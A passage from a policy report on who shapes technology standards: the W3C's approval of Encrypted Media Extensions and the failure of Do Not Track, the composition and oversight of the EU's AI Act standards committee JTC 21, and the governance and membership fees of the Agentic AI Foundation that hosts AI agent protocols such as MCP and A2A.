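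The EFF accepted that a sandbox was better than an unrestricted plug-in, but objected that nobody can rely on a sandbox unless independent researchers are free to test it and publish what they find. It made the same point about accessibility and competition, saying that the law allowed companies to block the activities on which EME's promised benefits depended. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for software that users can inspect and change, disputed the claim that Berners-Lee was powerless. *Response to Tim Berners-Lee's defeatist post about DRM in Web standards*, from its Day Against DRM, pointed out that he could refuse to make EME an official standard. Refusing would not have removed DRM from browsers, but it would have withheld the W3C's approval, which the companies evidently valued enough to spend years seeking.

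### The decision, the appeal and the vote

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), another American advocacy group, offered a late compromise in June 2017. Doctorow welcomed it as a meaningful proposal. Mark Watson of Netflix replied that it resembled something the Russian search company Yandex had suggested more than a year earlier (Watson, 2017). The parties did not reach an agreement.

On 6 July, Berners-Lee approved EME. W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* (2017) groups the objections under seven headings, with a response to each. On privacy, he told the editor to gather the rules for CDMs into one section. These rules prohibit a CDM from contacting other servers on its own and require that users be able to clear the data it stores. On accessibility, he had the editor clarify that captions must reach the viewer in usable form.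 He deferred a common standard for CDMs to a possible later version and ruled that preserving films was outside the W3C's scope.

He overruled the request for a covenant because members had not reached consensus on it and because he thought a minority should not block work the group was chartered to do. The W3C recommended that companies not use section 1201 against researchers and invited them to adopt guidelines on handling reports of flaws. According to Halpin, no company supported the guidelines, since most already had their own policies.

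Halpin (2017) also questioned the reasoning, writing to the group's mailing list that Berners-Lee could equally have found no consensus for EME, given the number of formal objections. The W3C treated EME as work already under way and the covenant as an addition to it, so the lack of agreement counted only against the covenant. In the IETF's dispute over TLS 1.3, the banks were the ones asking for an addition, so the same approach protected users.

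The EFF appealed on 12 July, by its account the first appeal in the W3C's history. To get a vote, it needed support from more than 5% of members, or at least 24 of the 475. Mercier (2017), the W3C's head of communications, announced on 31 July that it had enough. Members then had four weeks to approve or reject the decision to publish, or to abstain.

| Vote on the decision to publish EME | Members | Share of the 185 who voted |
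|---|---|---|
| For | 108 | 58.4% |
| Against | 57 | 30.8% |
| Abstained | 20 | 10.8% |

Excluding abstentions, 65.5% of votes supported publication. About six in ten members did not vote, so the 108 in favour made up 23% of the membership. The W3C did not need a larger majority, but the result would be hard to call consensus.

In its appeal, EFF (2017) wanted members to say whether the W3C should negotiate a covenant before publishing EME. The W3C sent out a ballot with a different question, which gave members no way to support both the video standard and the covenant. A member that wanted both could vote against the standard, or for it without the covenant.

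The W3C also did not disclose how each member voted. Techdirt, a technology news site that opposed EME, reports in *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved* that the W3C said it had asked members whether they would make their votes public and all had declined. Doctorow said that, as far as he knew, it hadn't asked, and that the W3C's leaders had censured the EFF for revealing even the rough proportions of an earlier vote. The W3C argues that confidentiality lets members speak frankly about their business. Confidentiality also prevents a company's customers from finding out how the company voted on their behalf.

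The W3C (2017) published EME as a full standard on 18 September. The announcement included praise from Netflix, Microsoft, the Motion Picture Association of America and others. The EFF resigned the same day. It wrote in its resignation letter that many members' representatives had privately called EME a terrible idea and hoped their employers were not on the wrong side. That claim comes from the losing party and nobody can verify it, but it fits a system in which each vote belongs to the organisation that pays the membership fee.

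The W3C's chief executive, Jeff Jaffe, argued that the critics had improved the standard even though they lost on the covenant, because their objections led to better security, privacy and accessibility (W3C's *Reflections on the EME debate*). The changes to the text partly support his claim, but they were mostly clarifications, and the W3C could not make a CDM comply with them.

### Did the predicted harms come?

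The W3C was right about plug-ins. Adobe stopped supporting Flash at the end of 2020, Microsoft stopped supporting Silverlight in 2021, and people now watch protected films in ordinary browsers without installing anything. The vote probably had little to do with this change, because the main browsers already included EME by 2017. *W3C Announces Publication of EME as a "Recommendation" or Web Standard*, an article in the trade magazine Streaming Media, predicted that official approval would change little. This supports Berners-Lee's claim that refusing to approve EME would not have kept DRM off the web.

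The EFF's warning about small browsers came true within two years. Samuel Maddock was developing Metastream, a browser for watching videos with friends, and asked Google for permission to use Widevine. In April 2019 he reported that Google had taken four months to reply and then refused, saying it did not support an open-source project of that kind. Brave, a better-known browser, also complained about delays, though its users can play Widevine video. The W3C had argued in 2017 that recent entrants to the market had managed to support EME with a popular CDM. Some had, but they needed a competitor's permission, which the standard did not guarantee.

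The record on security research is mixed. Halpin knew of no DRM lawsuit involving EME by the end of 2017, and since then there has been no widely reported case over EME between a W3C member and a security researcher. In 2023, Gwendal Patat, Mohamed Sabt and Pierre-Alain Fouque, who work in France, reported in *Your DRM Can Watch You Too* that many browsers released a distinctive Widevine identifier without asking the user, which websites could use to track people. The EME specification included a warning to browser makers about this. Their work shows that independent testing was still possible, and it found the kind of failure that the EFF had said only such testing would reveal.

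Google did use section 1201 in a different way. In November 2020, it had GitHub, a code-sharing site, remove copies of a tool that extracted Widevine keys. The tool's developer had presented it as a demonstration of a weakness, but pirates could use it too. The covenant covered only lawsuits, so it would not have prohibited Google's notice to GitHub, although a notice is less threatening from a company that has promised not to sue.

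There is much less evidence about accessibility. No prominent lawsuit has targeted anyone for adapting a film for disabled viewers. But developers may have dropped projects on legal advice, so the absence of lawsuits doesn't show how many tools the law discouraged.

Every three years, the US Librarian of Congress can exempt particular activities from section 1201, and advocates must ask for existing exemptions to be renewed. In 2018 the Librarian widened an exemption for security research and allowed schools and universities to add captions and audio descriptions for students with disabilities. These exemptions protect people who bypass DRM for those purposes, but not people who distribute tools for doing so. The EFF supported a lawsuit that challenged section 1201 as a restriction on free speech, but a federal appeals court rejected that argument in August 2024. Efforts to change the law,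 as Berners-Lee advised, have therefore brought only narrow exemptions.

### Was this capture?

Carpenter and Moss would ask critics for a benchmark, a shift away from it, and evidence that companies intended and caused the shift. The W3C's own Technical Architecture Group supplied a usable benchmark in November 2015, when it declared that the web is secure because many people can test it, and that W3C policy should ensure that "such broad testing and audit continues to be possible". The group included members from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, so the benchmark came partly from the industry itself.

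The W3C then published a standard that relies on components researchers may be afraid to test, without any protection for them. The text did not get worse for users over time, and its privacy rules became clearer. The W3C departed from the benchmark by omitting the covenant. This omission most closely resembles what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms prevent a rule from being made.

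It is easier to establish what the companies did than why they did it. Netflix proposed EME, and employees of Netflix, Microsoft and Google edited it. By Halpin's count, which excluded invited experts, browser and DRM makers made up 53% of the working group's participants, while civil society and accessibility experts made up 4% each. The group's chair, Paul Cotton of Microsoft, declined to discuss the covenant there because it was not in the charter. He applied the charter correctly, and the Advisory Committee was discussing the covenant at the time.

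Companies had reasons to refuse that don't involve harming the public. Halpin suggests that many vendors found the covenant unacceptable because it would have overridden their existing commitments on enforcing the DMCA without giving them a benefit like the one they get from sharing patents. Some may have feared that pirates would exploit it. The votes and discussions are confidential, so outsiders can't tell which of these motives prevailed or whether the largest companies decided the outcome.

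The evidence therefore shows an advantage for a few vendors but doesn't establish capture. Google and Microsoft sell or license a component that competing browsers need, and they helped write the standard that gives it a place in every browser. If this was capture, it was the weak kind, since most viewers were probably better off with EME than with Flash, though they might have been better off still with EME and a covenant.

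### Do Not Track: defeat by deadlock

User advocates lost a vote in the EME dispute, but they also lost a dispute over online tracking in which the W3C never adopted a rule against them. Advertising networks follow people from site to site, for example to show shoes to someone who looked at shoes elsewhere. Do Not Track was a browser setting that added a short signal to every request, asking websites not to track the user. Unlike an ad blocker, it couldn't stop tracking by itself and worked only if the company receiving the signal chose to comply.

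American regulators endorsed the idea of a Do Not Track setting in December 2010, Firefox added one in 2011, and other browsers followed. That September, the W3C formed a working group to define the signal and what companies that received it must do. Its members included browser makers, advertising companies, academics and privacy advocates. In February 2012, at an event at the White House, the main American advertising alliance promised to honour the signal. Advertisers seem to have had a strong reason to negotiate while Congress was considering bills on the subject.

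The group easily agreed on how a browser should send the signal but could not agree on what "tracking" meant. Advertisers were willing to stop targeting ads based on a person's browsing, but wanted to keep collecting data for purposes such as market research. Privacy advocates thought people who asked not to be tracked would expect the collection to stop. Advertisers could reply that advertising paid for free websites, and that advocates were asking them to give up data that competitors outside the agreement would keep.

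Microsoft made matters worse in 2012 by announcing that its new browser would send the signal by default. This protected people who never change their settings, who are the least likely to have a representative in a working group. But it let advertisers argue that the signal no longer reflected anyone's choice. Roy Fielding of Adobe, an editor of the specification, wrote a change that made Apache, a popular web server, ignore the signal from Microsoft's browser.

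In July 2013, the group's chairs rejected the advertising industry's proposal as a basis for further work. Later that month Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher and a leading advocate of the signal, resigned because he saw no prospect of agreement. The advertising alliance left in September. The remaining members produced drafts, but few companies adopted them. The W3C closed the group in January 2019, citing the lack of use. Apple then removed the setting from its browser because an unusual setting can help trackers tell users apart.

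Users lost this dispute because companies could keep tracking people until the group agreed, so advertisers lost nothing when a year passed without an agreement. Privacy advocates had to keep attending meetings for years just to have a chance of changing this. No majority outvoted the advocates, and the chairs sided with them on the industry's proposal. The AI Preferences work at the IETF has a similar weakness wherever no law requires AI companies to respect a website's signal.

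Global Privacy Control, a successor to Do Not Track, shows how much this default matters. It is a similar browser signal, but California's privacy rules require covered businesses to treat it as a valid request not to sell or share a person's data. In 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general that it had, among other things, ignored such signals.

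## Who writes Europe's AI standards?

The EU's AI Act gives standards legal force through the presumption of conformity, so the people who write them influence what the law requires in practice. No official body publishes a list of these writers, and two attempts to count them have produced opposite answers on whether industry is in the majority.

### From a request to a citation

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. It amended the request in 2025 to match the final Act. The Commission left out ETSI, the telecoms body that published the TLS variant for banks. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that the Commission did so because it thought American and Chinese companies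 had become dominant there.

JTC 21, the joint committee on AI, has five working groups. A draft from one of them passes through these steps:

| Step | Who decides | What users' organisations can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission, after national governments vote on it in a committee | Advise: the Commission consults the Annex III organisations |
| Drafting | Experts in a working group, by consensus | Send experts, who can propose text and object |
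| Public enquiry | National standards bodies, by weighted vote | Comment, as anyone in a member country can |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies, by weighted vote; CEN and CENELEC may skip this step for some AI standards | Give an opinion |
| Assessment and citation | The Commission | Nothing formal |
| Objection after citation | A national government or the European Parliament can object; the Commission then keeps, restricts or withdraws the citation | Ask a government or the Parliament to object |

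The quality management standard, EN 18286, is the first AI Act standard to complete the whole process. Its working group agreed on a draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) runs to help outsiders follow JTC 21. The public enquiry closed in January 2026, and CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that a formal approval vote ended on 11 June. The standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

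Consumer groups and trade unions have no vote at any of these steps. The four Annex III organisations, which receive EU grants, can submit a formal opinion on a draft. They are ANEC for consumers, ETUC for workers, ECOS for the environment and Small Business Standards (SBS) for small firms. In slides from a January training event, ETUC called the right to submit an opinion "nice to have" but with "limited teeth" (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). ETUC could also try to influence the votes by joining national committees, but it doesn't have 34 experts to send, one for each member country.

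The European Commission has more influence on the drafts than the table suggests. It told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. They explain the law to the experts and warn them about problems that could stop a standard from being cited, but they don't write the text or vote. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found faults, including in how detailed the technical requirements were. The Commission later asked for so many improvements to the cybersecurity draft that the experts had to rewrite it.

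### Two counts of the experts

Corporate Europe Observatory asked JTC 21's secretariat for a list of participants but got no answer, so it searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 on their profiles. It added people whom others described as members, and a few from sources such as conference programmes. It found 143 people.

| Group | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
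| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that corporate interests, counting both companies and consultancies, made up 55% of the committee. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but most of those firms had only one representative. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee.

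The researchers acknowledged that they could not confirm every person's membership and that their list was incomplete. The Commission knew of more than 200 registered experts, so the list covered at most about 70% of them. It may also overrepresent consultants, because a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has a commercial reason to advertise a place on the committee, and a civil servant has much less reason to. The researchers, however, saw no reason to think that some kinds of members would be more likely than others to mention JTC 21 online.

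The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), dated 8 January, acknowledged that industry was in the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later, however, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, based on a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness had sent to members in March 2025.

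The treatment of consultants could explain most of the gap. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 65 people (45%) who worked for neither a company nor a consultancy. If the 24 consultants count as independents, the non-industry group grows to 89 people (62%). Reclassifying only seven consultants would create a non-industry majority.

Some consultants have close ties to industry, while others may be independent. Deloitte and Ernst & Young, which advise many large companies, each have several people in JTC 21, but a retired engineer who works alone may be as independent as a professor. Consultants don't have to declare whose interests they are paid to represent, and speakers at JTC 21 meetings give only a name and a country. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources believed that large companies paid consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies had no office.

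The Commission did not say how many people answered the questionnaire, and the results are on an online platform that only participants and a few officials can open. Experts who care about inclusiveness were probably more likely to reply, so the difference between the two counts may reflect who replied as well as how consultants described themselves.

Neither count measures how much work each person does. One official who works with a national AI committee estimated that about twenty people there followed the subject and at most five wrote the standards. Another expert described seven people from different countries who raised their hands, made nearly the same point, and turned out to have the same line manager. Companies can send as many people as they like to the working groups, as they can at the IETF.

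A few advocates do have influential positions. SBS provides the convenor, or chair, of the working group responsible for EN 18286 and the standards on risk management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads the inclusiveness task group, and ANEC has experts in all five working groups. Groups with fewer resources have a harder time. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to the documents had taken nine months.

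### The national committees that vote

Experts in the working groups write the text, but the national standards bodies vote on it. Each body takes its position from a mirror committee. Corporate Europe Observatory has counted the members of the three committees that publish enough information about their membership.

Industry made up more than half of the French committee, academics and researchers 18%, and civil society 4%. In Britain, whose standards body still takes part in European work, more than half of the committee's 89 members came from industry, about a fifth were academics and two came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the committee's 52 members came from industry, and branches of the Dutch company Philips outnumbered civil-society organisations. These figures don't contradict the questionnaire's results, which covered JTC 21's working groups. At least in these three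 countries, the committees that vote on AI standards seem to have very few members representing users.

The structure favours multinationals. A small German company can join the German committee, while Google can join one in each country where it has an office, and membership fees matter little to a company of that size. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in the work for a long time, said that in a large company's place he would send his best people to France and Germany, repeat their arguments in other countries, and settle the matter before it reached the European level.

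Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. In February 2024, shortly before the EU adopted the AI Act, JTC 21 held its plenary meeting in Microsoft's Dublin office. Amazon sponsored the plenary in Turin that November. The Commission said that host countries take turns and choose the venue, and that a university hosted the meeting after Dublin.

Hosting a meeting is weak evidence of influence over the resulting text. Standards bodies' rules require a head of delegation to present the position the national committee agreed on. But that person usually attends every national meeting and can influence the position before anyone votes. One JTC 21 expert said that a delegate could abstain in a way that led everyone else to object.

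### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

European standards often start as international ones. Under agreements with ISO and IEC, the European bodies give priority to international work if it meets European legal and market needs. About 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct copies of international standards at the end of 2023. This lets companies that sell worldwide build to one set of rules. But the Annex III organisations have no automatic right to join SC 42, the international AI committee. A Huawei executive chaired the committee when Corporate Europe Observatory investigated.

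One of SC 42's standards, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work. When JTC 21 began to consider quality management, large American technology companies pushed it to use ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act, according to an expert who sat on both committees. A Microsoft employee, Marta Janczarski, had edited the standard at SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the project.

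Other experts thought ISO/IEC 42001 was a poor fit. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, said that it deals with an organisation and its processes, while the Act deals with products. A more serious problem was that ISO and the Act define "risk" differently. ISO generally defines it as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on objectives, and an organisation normally starts from its own objectives. The Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm.

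Suppose a program that ranks job applicants marks down people with career gaps, many of whom are parents or have been ill. A company applying ISO's definition could weigh the chance of a lawsuit and bad publicity against the money the program saves, and decide the risk is acceptable. Under the Act's definition, the harm to the applicants counts even if the company loses nothing.

The experts agreed to go through the international standard line by line, keeping what fit and changing the rest. The dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year. Some of those involved suspected that large companies welcomed the delay because they wanted the work to stay at the global level, but they offered no proof of intent. The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirements because the two differed on risk and on the purpose of the management system.

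ANEC and its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. In *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), CEN and CENELEC describe it as part of a wider set of related standards that apply to every sector. ISO/IEC 42001 went through its own public enquiry for adoption as a European standard, but it does not cover all of the AI Act's quality management requirements.

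The account of who pushed for what comes mainly from one anonymous expert, although the Commission's ruling confirms that the standard and the Act did not match. If the account is right, the companies tried to keep a weaker text and failed. Here the Act provided the benchmark that Carpenter and Moss ask for, and the Commission could refuse to cite a standard that did not meet it. The same expert says nobody at SC 42 had questioned the definition of risk until it came up in JTC 21. Outside the EU, companies can still follow the international standard, which keeps that definition.

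The Commission's check may be less effective against smaller borrowings. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing were highly similar to ISO and IEC standards, according to a dashboard the committee published in 2024. Six of the seven source standards with a named editor had an editor from a company.

### Does industry need to be in the majority?

The Commission argues that industry has to play a central role. People who turn legal requirements into technical specifications need to understand how companies build AI systems. Companies are also the main users of the standards, which protect nobody if companies can't apply them.

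Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to use rules like those for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude every company that supplies AI systems. That is a good reason not to copy the conflict-of-interest rule, but a much weaker reason to let consultants keep their clients secret, since disclosure would not exclude anyone. The Commission also said it would have to assess how publishing participants' names or drafts would affect CEN-CENELEC's business model. National standards bodies sell the finished standards, so free drafts could plausibly reduce their income, though publishing participants' names probably would not.

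The need for industry expertise is easiest to defend on engineering questions. Most earlier harmonised standards dealt with product safety, such as whether a toy catches fire or contains a dangerous chemical. The French academics Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell observed that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. The Ada Lovelace Institute's objection applies to this use of standards. An engineer can measure how much more often a recruitment program rejects women than men, but how large a gap to accept is a political choice.

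Shrishak warned that a company could follow every step a standard lists for finding and reducing bias in its data and still harm people. Hallensleben agreed that standards that describe a process make an outcome harder to enforce. The Commission acknowledges that covering rights in a product safety law may seem a new challenge, but says many more experts in law and fundamental rights are involved than for other product laws. They include experts from 5Rights, which works on children's rights, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies.

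EN 18286 leaves most of these questions open because it sets no thresholds. JTC 21 was still drafting the standards on bias, data quality and risk management in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government summary.

### Two court rulings

Two rulings by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, have changed the status of harmonised standards. The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), came from Ireland, where a builder had sued a supplier over crushed rock that swelled and damaged a building. The national judges needed to know what a harmonised standard on such material meant. The Court held that it could interpret the standard because harmonised standards are part of EU law, even though private bodies write them. It also relied on the Commission's duty to monitor the standard's development in detail and check the final draft.

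The Commission then tightened its procedures. It now publishes citations in the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation, and it has written guidance for officials on checking standards. The closer scrutiny of JTC 21's drafts is part of the same change.

The second ruling, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), concerned who may read the standards. Two non-profits had asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, on the safety of toys and on nickel in products that touch the skin. Johansen's *When the technical meets the political* recounts how the Commission refused and a lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021. The Court of Justice overturned that decision on 5 March 2024, finding that the public interest in disclosure overrode the standards bodies' interest in selling the texts.

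A citizen can therefore now ask the Commission for a copy of EN 18286. But a standard is finished by the time it is cited, so anyone who wants to change it needs to see it earlier. The Commission argues that the ruling does not apply to drafts, agendas or minutes because they have no legal effect, and that it must refuse access to them because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Anjinho observed in the European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not taken a position on such documents or on lists of participants. Another case would have to settle whether the ruling covers them.

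The public can see a draft only at the enquiry. National bodies may close their consultations before the European deadline, so an organisation has to check each country's dates. Experts who took part earlier can say little in public about who argued for what. When they use information that isn't in the official minutes, which only participants can see, CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct prohibits them from revealing other participants' identities or employers unless those participants agree.

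### The Ombudsman's decision

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on quality and risk management. The Commission replied in August that the responsible department did not receive the agendas and minutes directly or hold documents showing the experts' affiliations. Five Commission officials could open JTC 21's folders on the online platform, where the Commission had earlier said minutes are posted after each meeting. The platform lists the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. The Commission seems to distinguish between holding a document and being able to open it.

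Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, make consultants disclose their clients, and improve the balance of interests. Anjinho opened an inquiry in September. The Commission replied in detail the following February, and she then asked for a meeting to discuss which legal powers the Commission had to make the standards bodies more open.

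The European Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and was reviewing the substance of standards before approving them. She also noted its work to bring in more civil-society participants. But she stressed that procedures for writing measures important to EU law should be transparent, and suggested ways for the Commission to encourage the standards bodies to be more open.

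The finding counters the claim that the Commission simply hands lawmaking to private companies, but it is weaker evidence of how CEN and CENELEC behave. Both are private organisations outside the Ombudsman's remit, so she could only judge how the Commission supervises them. Her suggestions aren't binding, and at the time of the decision the public still had no official list of the experts' employers.

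### Drafting faster

The Commission wanted the standards finished in 2025. Its representatives blamed most of the delay on a shortage of technical experts. The experts also have to work through a lot of comments on the drafts. The risk management draft alone had more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions.

In autumn 2025, the technical board of CEN and CENELEC adopted a series of emergency measures. On 30 September, it postponed new AI projects that were not part of the Commission's request. In mid-October, it allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard without a formal vote if national bodies had approved the draft at the public enquiry. It also asked JTC 21 to set up small groups of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts before the working groups made final comments. According to ETUC, a new calendar then strictly limited the time for resolving comments.

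Some JTC 21 experts raised concerns, and the chair took these into account in a plan for applying the measures. The measures carry risks for people with less time. Skipping the formal vote removes a check, because that vote lets national bodies reject a text after they have seen how the comments changed it. A small drafting group also favors experts whose employers pay them to work on standards full-time. ANEC and ETUC may be active enough to get into these groups, but a volunteer who joins late will find it much harder.

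Delay had also become a problem for everyone, including consumer groups, which have to pay for every extra month of meetings. The catalogue records a formal approval vote for EN 18286, so the experts apparently did not use the shortcut.

The AI Act's deadlines affect who gains from delays in writing standards. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that they apply only once supporting tools such as harmonised standards were available, with final deadlines of December 2027 and August 2028. Companies, especially small firms without lawyers, could fairly object to having to meet requirements before anyone had explained in detail how to do so. But under this proposal, a company that wanted no rules could have gained from every month of argument in JTC 21. Advertisers were in the same position during the W3C's work on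 Do Not Track.

In 2026, the Parliament and national governments agreed on fixed dates instead. The rules will apply to uses such as recruitment from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into products that already have EU safety rules from 2 August 2028. Companies can no longer postpone their duties by holding up a standard, and most will want the standards ready in time. But a working group might also leave out a difficult requirement to finish on schedule. JTC 21 had already set aside a catalogue of AI risks to finish the risk management standard sooner, and planned to return to the catalogue in 2026.

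### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU used a different process for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Act provides for a voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply until harmonised standards exist. The Commission's AI Office ran the drafting and appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake.

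Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed an interest in taking part in drafting the code, and the Commission received 430 submissions. The AI Office also invited the companies that make the models to dedicated workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, which other stakeholders did not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory expected these companies to do most of the work on the content. The AI Office had a practical reason to give them more time, since the code is voluntary and would achieve little if they refused to sign it.

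Advocates could not reply to what the model makers told the chairs in private, whereas in JTC 21 they sit in the same working groups as company experts and can answer them immediately. In other respects, the code's process was more open. Independent experts wrote the text instead of company employees, and the AI Office published drafts before the final version in July 2025. Anyone could compare the drafts and see which commitments had become weaker, although the drafts did not show who had asked for the changes.

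## Who governs the protocols that AI agents use?

Companies wrote most of the protocols that AI agents use and later handed several to foundations and industry associations, where the companies' engineers still do much of the work. The European Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the AI Act, but these protocols are not subject to a similar check.

### What the protocols decide for users

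Different protocols cover different steps of one task. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant that urgently needs an ingredient. Its agent reads the restaurant's stock system through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data. It then uses the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) to ask suppliers' agents for prices and delivery times. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) structures the checkout, and AP2 supplies proof that somebody authorised the purchase.

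A home user's assistant could work in the same way. Four choices in the design affect that user most.

Agent protocols can set rules for when an assistant must ask permission. Under the November 2025 version of Model Context Protocol (2025), users must "explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". But the specification states that the protocol can't enforce this, and it leaves the consent screens to the companies that build the applications. Nobody checks whether users who click "allow" understand what they are agreeing to. The specification also only recommends, rather than requires, that a person be able to refuse each use of a tool.

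Protocol designers also choose what the system records. AP2 leaves a signed record of a purchase. MCP's Logging feature carries diagnostic messages from a tool to the application and was never meant as a history of what an agent did for its user. The maintainers deprecated it in July 2026, though it will keep working for at least a year (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Whether people can look up which emails their assistant read therefore depends on the company that makes the assistant.

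Revoking access is also harder than granting it. MCP relies on OAuth, the system behind many "sign in with Google" buttons. A calendar service, for example, gives the assistant a token, a kind of temporary key that the service can cancel. Someone who has connected an assistant to a dozen services may need to visit each one's settings page to be sure the assistant no longer has access.

The last choice is who pays for a mistake. Suppose an agent is told to buy one ink cartridge and buys a case of them for $600. American law limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised payments, typically to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card, according to *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. These limits may not apply here, because the payment may count as authorised. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, explains that the law presumes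 a debit card payment was authorised if the consumer gave the agent the card details, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer wanted. Credit card holders have more protection, since they can dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed.

Protocols can't change these laws, but the records they create will be the evidence in a dispute. If the signed mandate reads "ink, up to $600", it protects the shop and the bank when the customer disputes the purchase. Courtney Robinson of the finance platform Akoya said in Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming* (2026) that liability is "wide open right now" and that companies are negotiating it among themselves. Chargeflow (2026), which sells merchants help with payment disputes, found that no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK in November 2026 was written for purchases by agents.

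### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 to hold three projects. Anthropic contributed MCP; the payments company Block contributed goose, an open-source agent; and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions about a software project (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Google's A2A joined in August 2026, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported. By late October the foundation hosted ten projects, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026).

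What members of the Agentic AI Foundation can do depends on the fee they pay. The table is based on the fee page the foundation published in October 2026. Organisations that don't belong to the Linux Foundation pay $5,000 to $20,000 more.

| Tier | Annual fee | Place on the board | Other rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum: eight places, all taken | $350,000 | One guaranteed seat each | Direct input on strategy, policy and which projects to admit |
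| Gold | $200,000 | May nominate someone for an elected seat that Gold members share | May chair working groups |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | None listed | May chair working groups and nominate people for committees |
| Associate: approved non-profits, universities and government bodies | Free | None | May take part in working groups and propose new ones; no vote |

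DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation* lists eight Platinum members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. No other company can buy a guaranteed seat.

Within a day of the launch, Melvin Carvalho criticized the fees on a W3C mailing list, saying that this looked like "a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025) replied in *Agentic AI Foundation* that such fees mostly pay the salaries of the people who run these bodies, and linked to the W3C's price list. Staff do have to be paid, but the W3C members that pay the most have one vote each, the same as a small charity, whereas the Agentic AI Foundation sells different rights at different prices.

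The board sets strategy and budgets. It appointed a technical committee, with one representative from each Platinum member, to set the requirements for new projects and review proposals. David Nalley, who chairs the board and works for Amazon Web Services, writes in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026) that the committee meets every two weeks and that anyone may observe the meetings and watch the recordings. The board also created seven working groups, including groups on identity and trust, security and privacy, and agentic commerce. They are open to members of every tier and draft proposals for the board and the technical committee. At the start, Platinum and Gold members chaired all seven.

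Outsiders can therefore see more here than in JTC 21, which publishes neither its minutes nor a list of participants. But being able to watch a committee doesn't give them a vote on it, and the foundation does not offer similar access to its board meetings.

### Who represents users there?

The Agentic AI Foundation had 146 members in February 2026 and 190 in May (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members*, 2026). On 22 October it announced that it had reached 305 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

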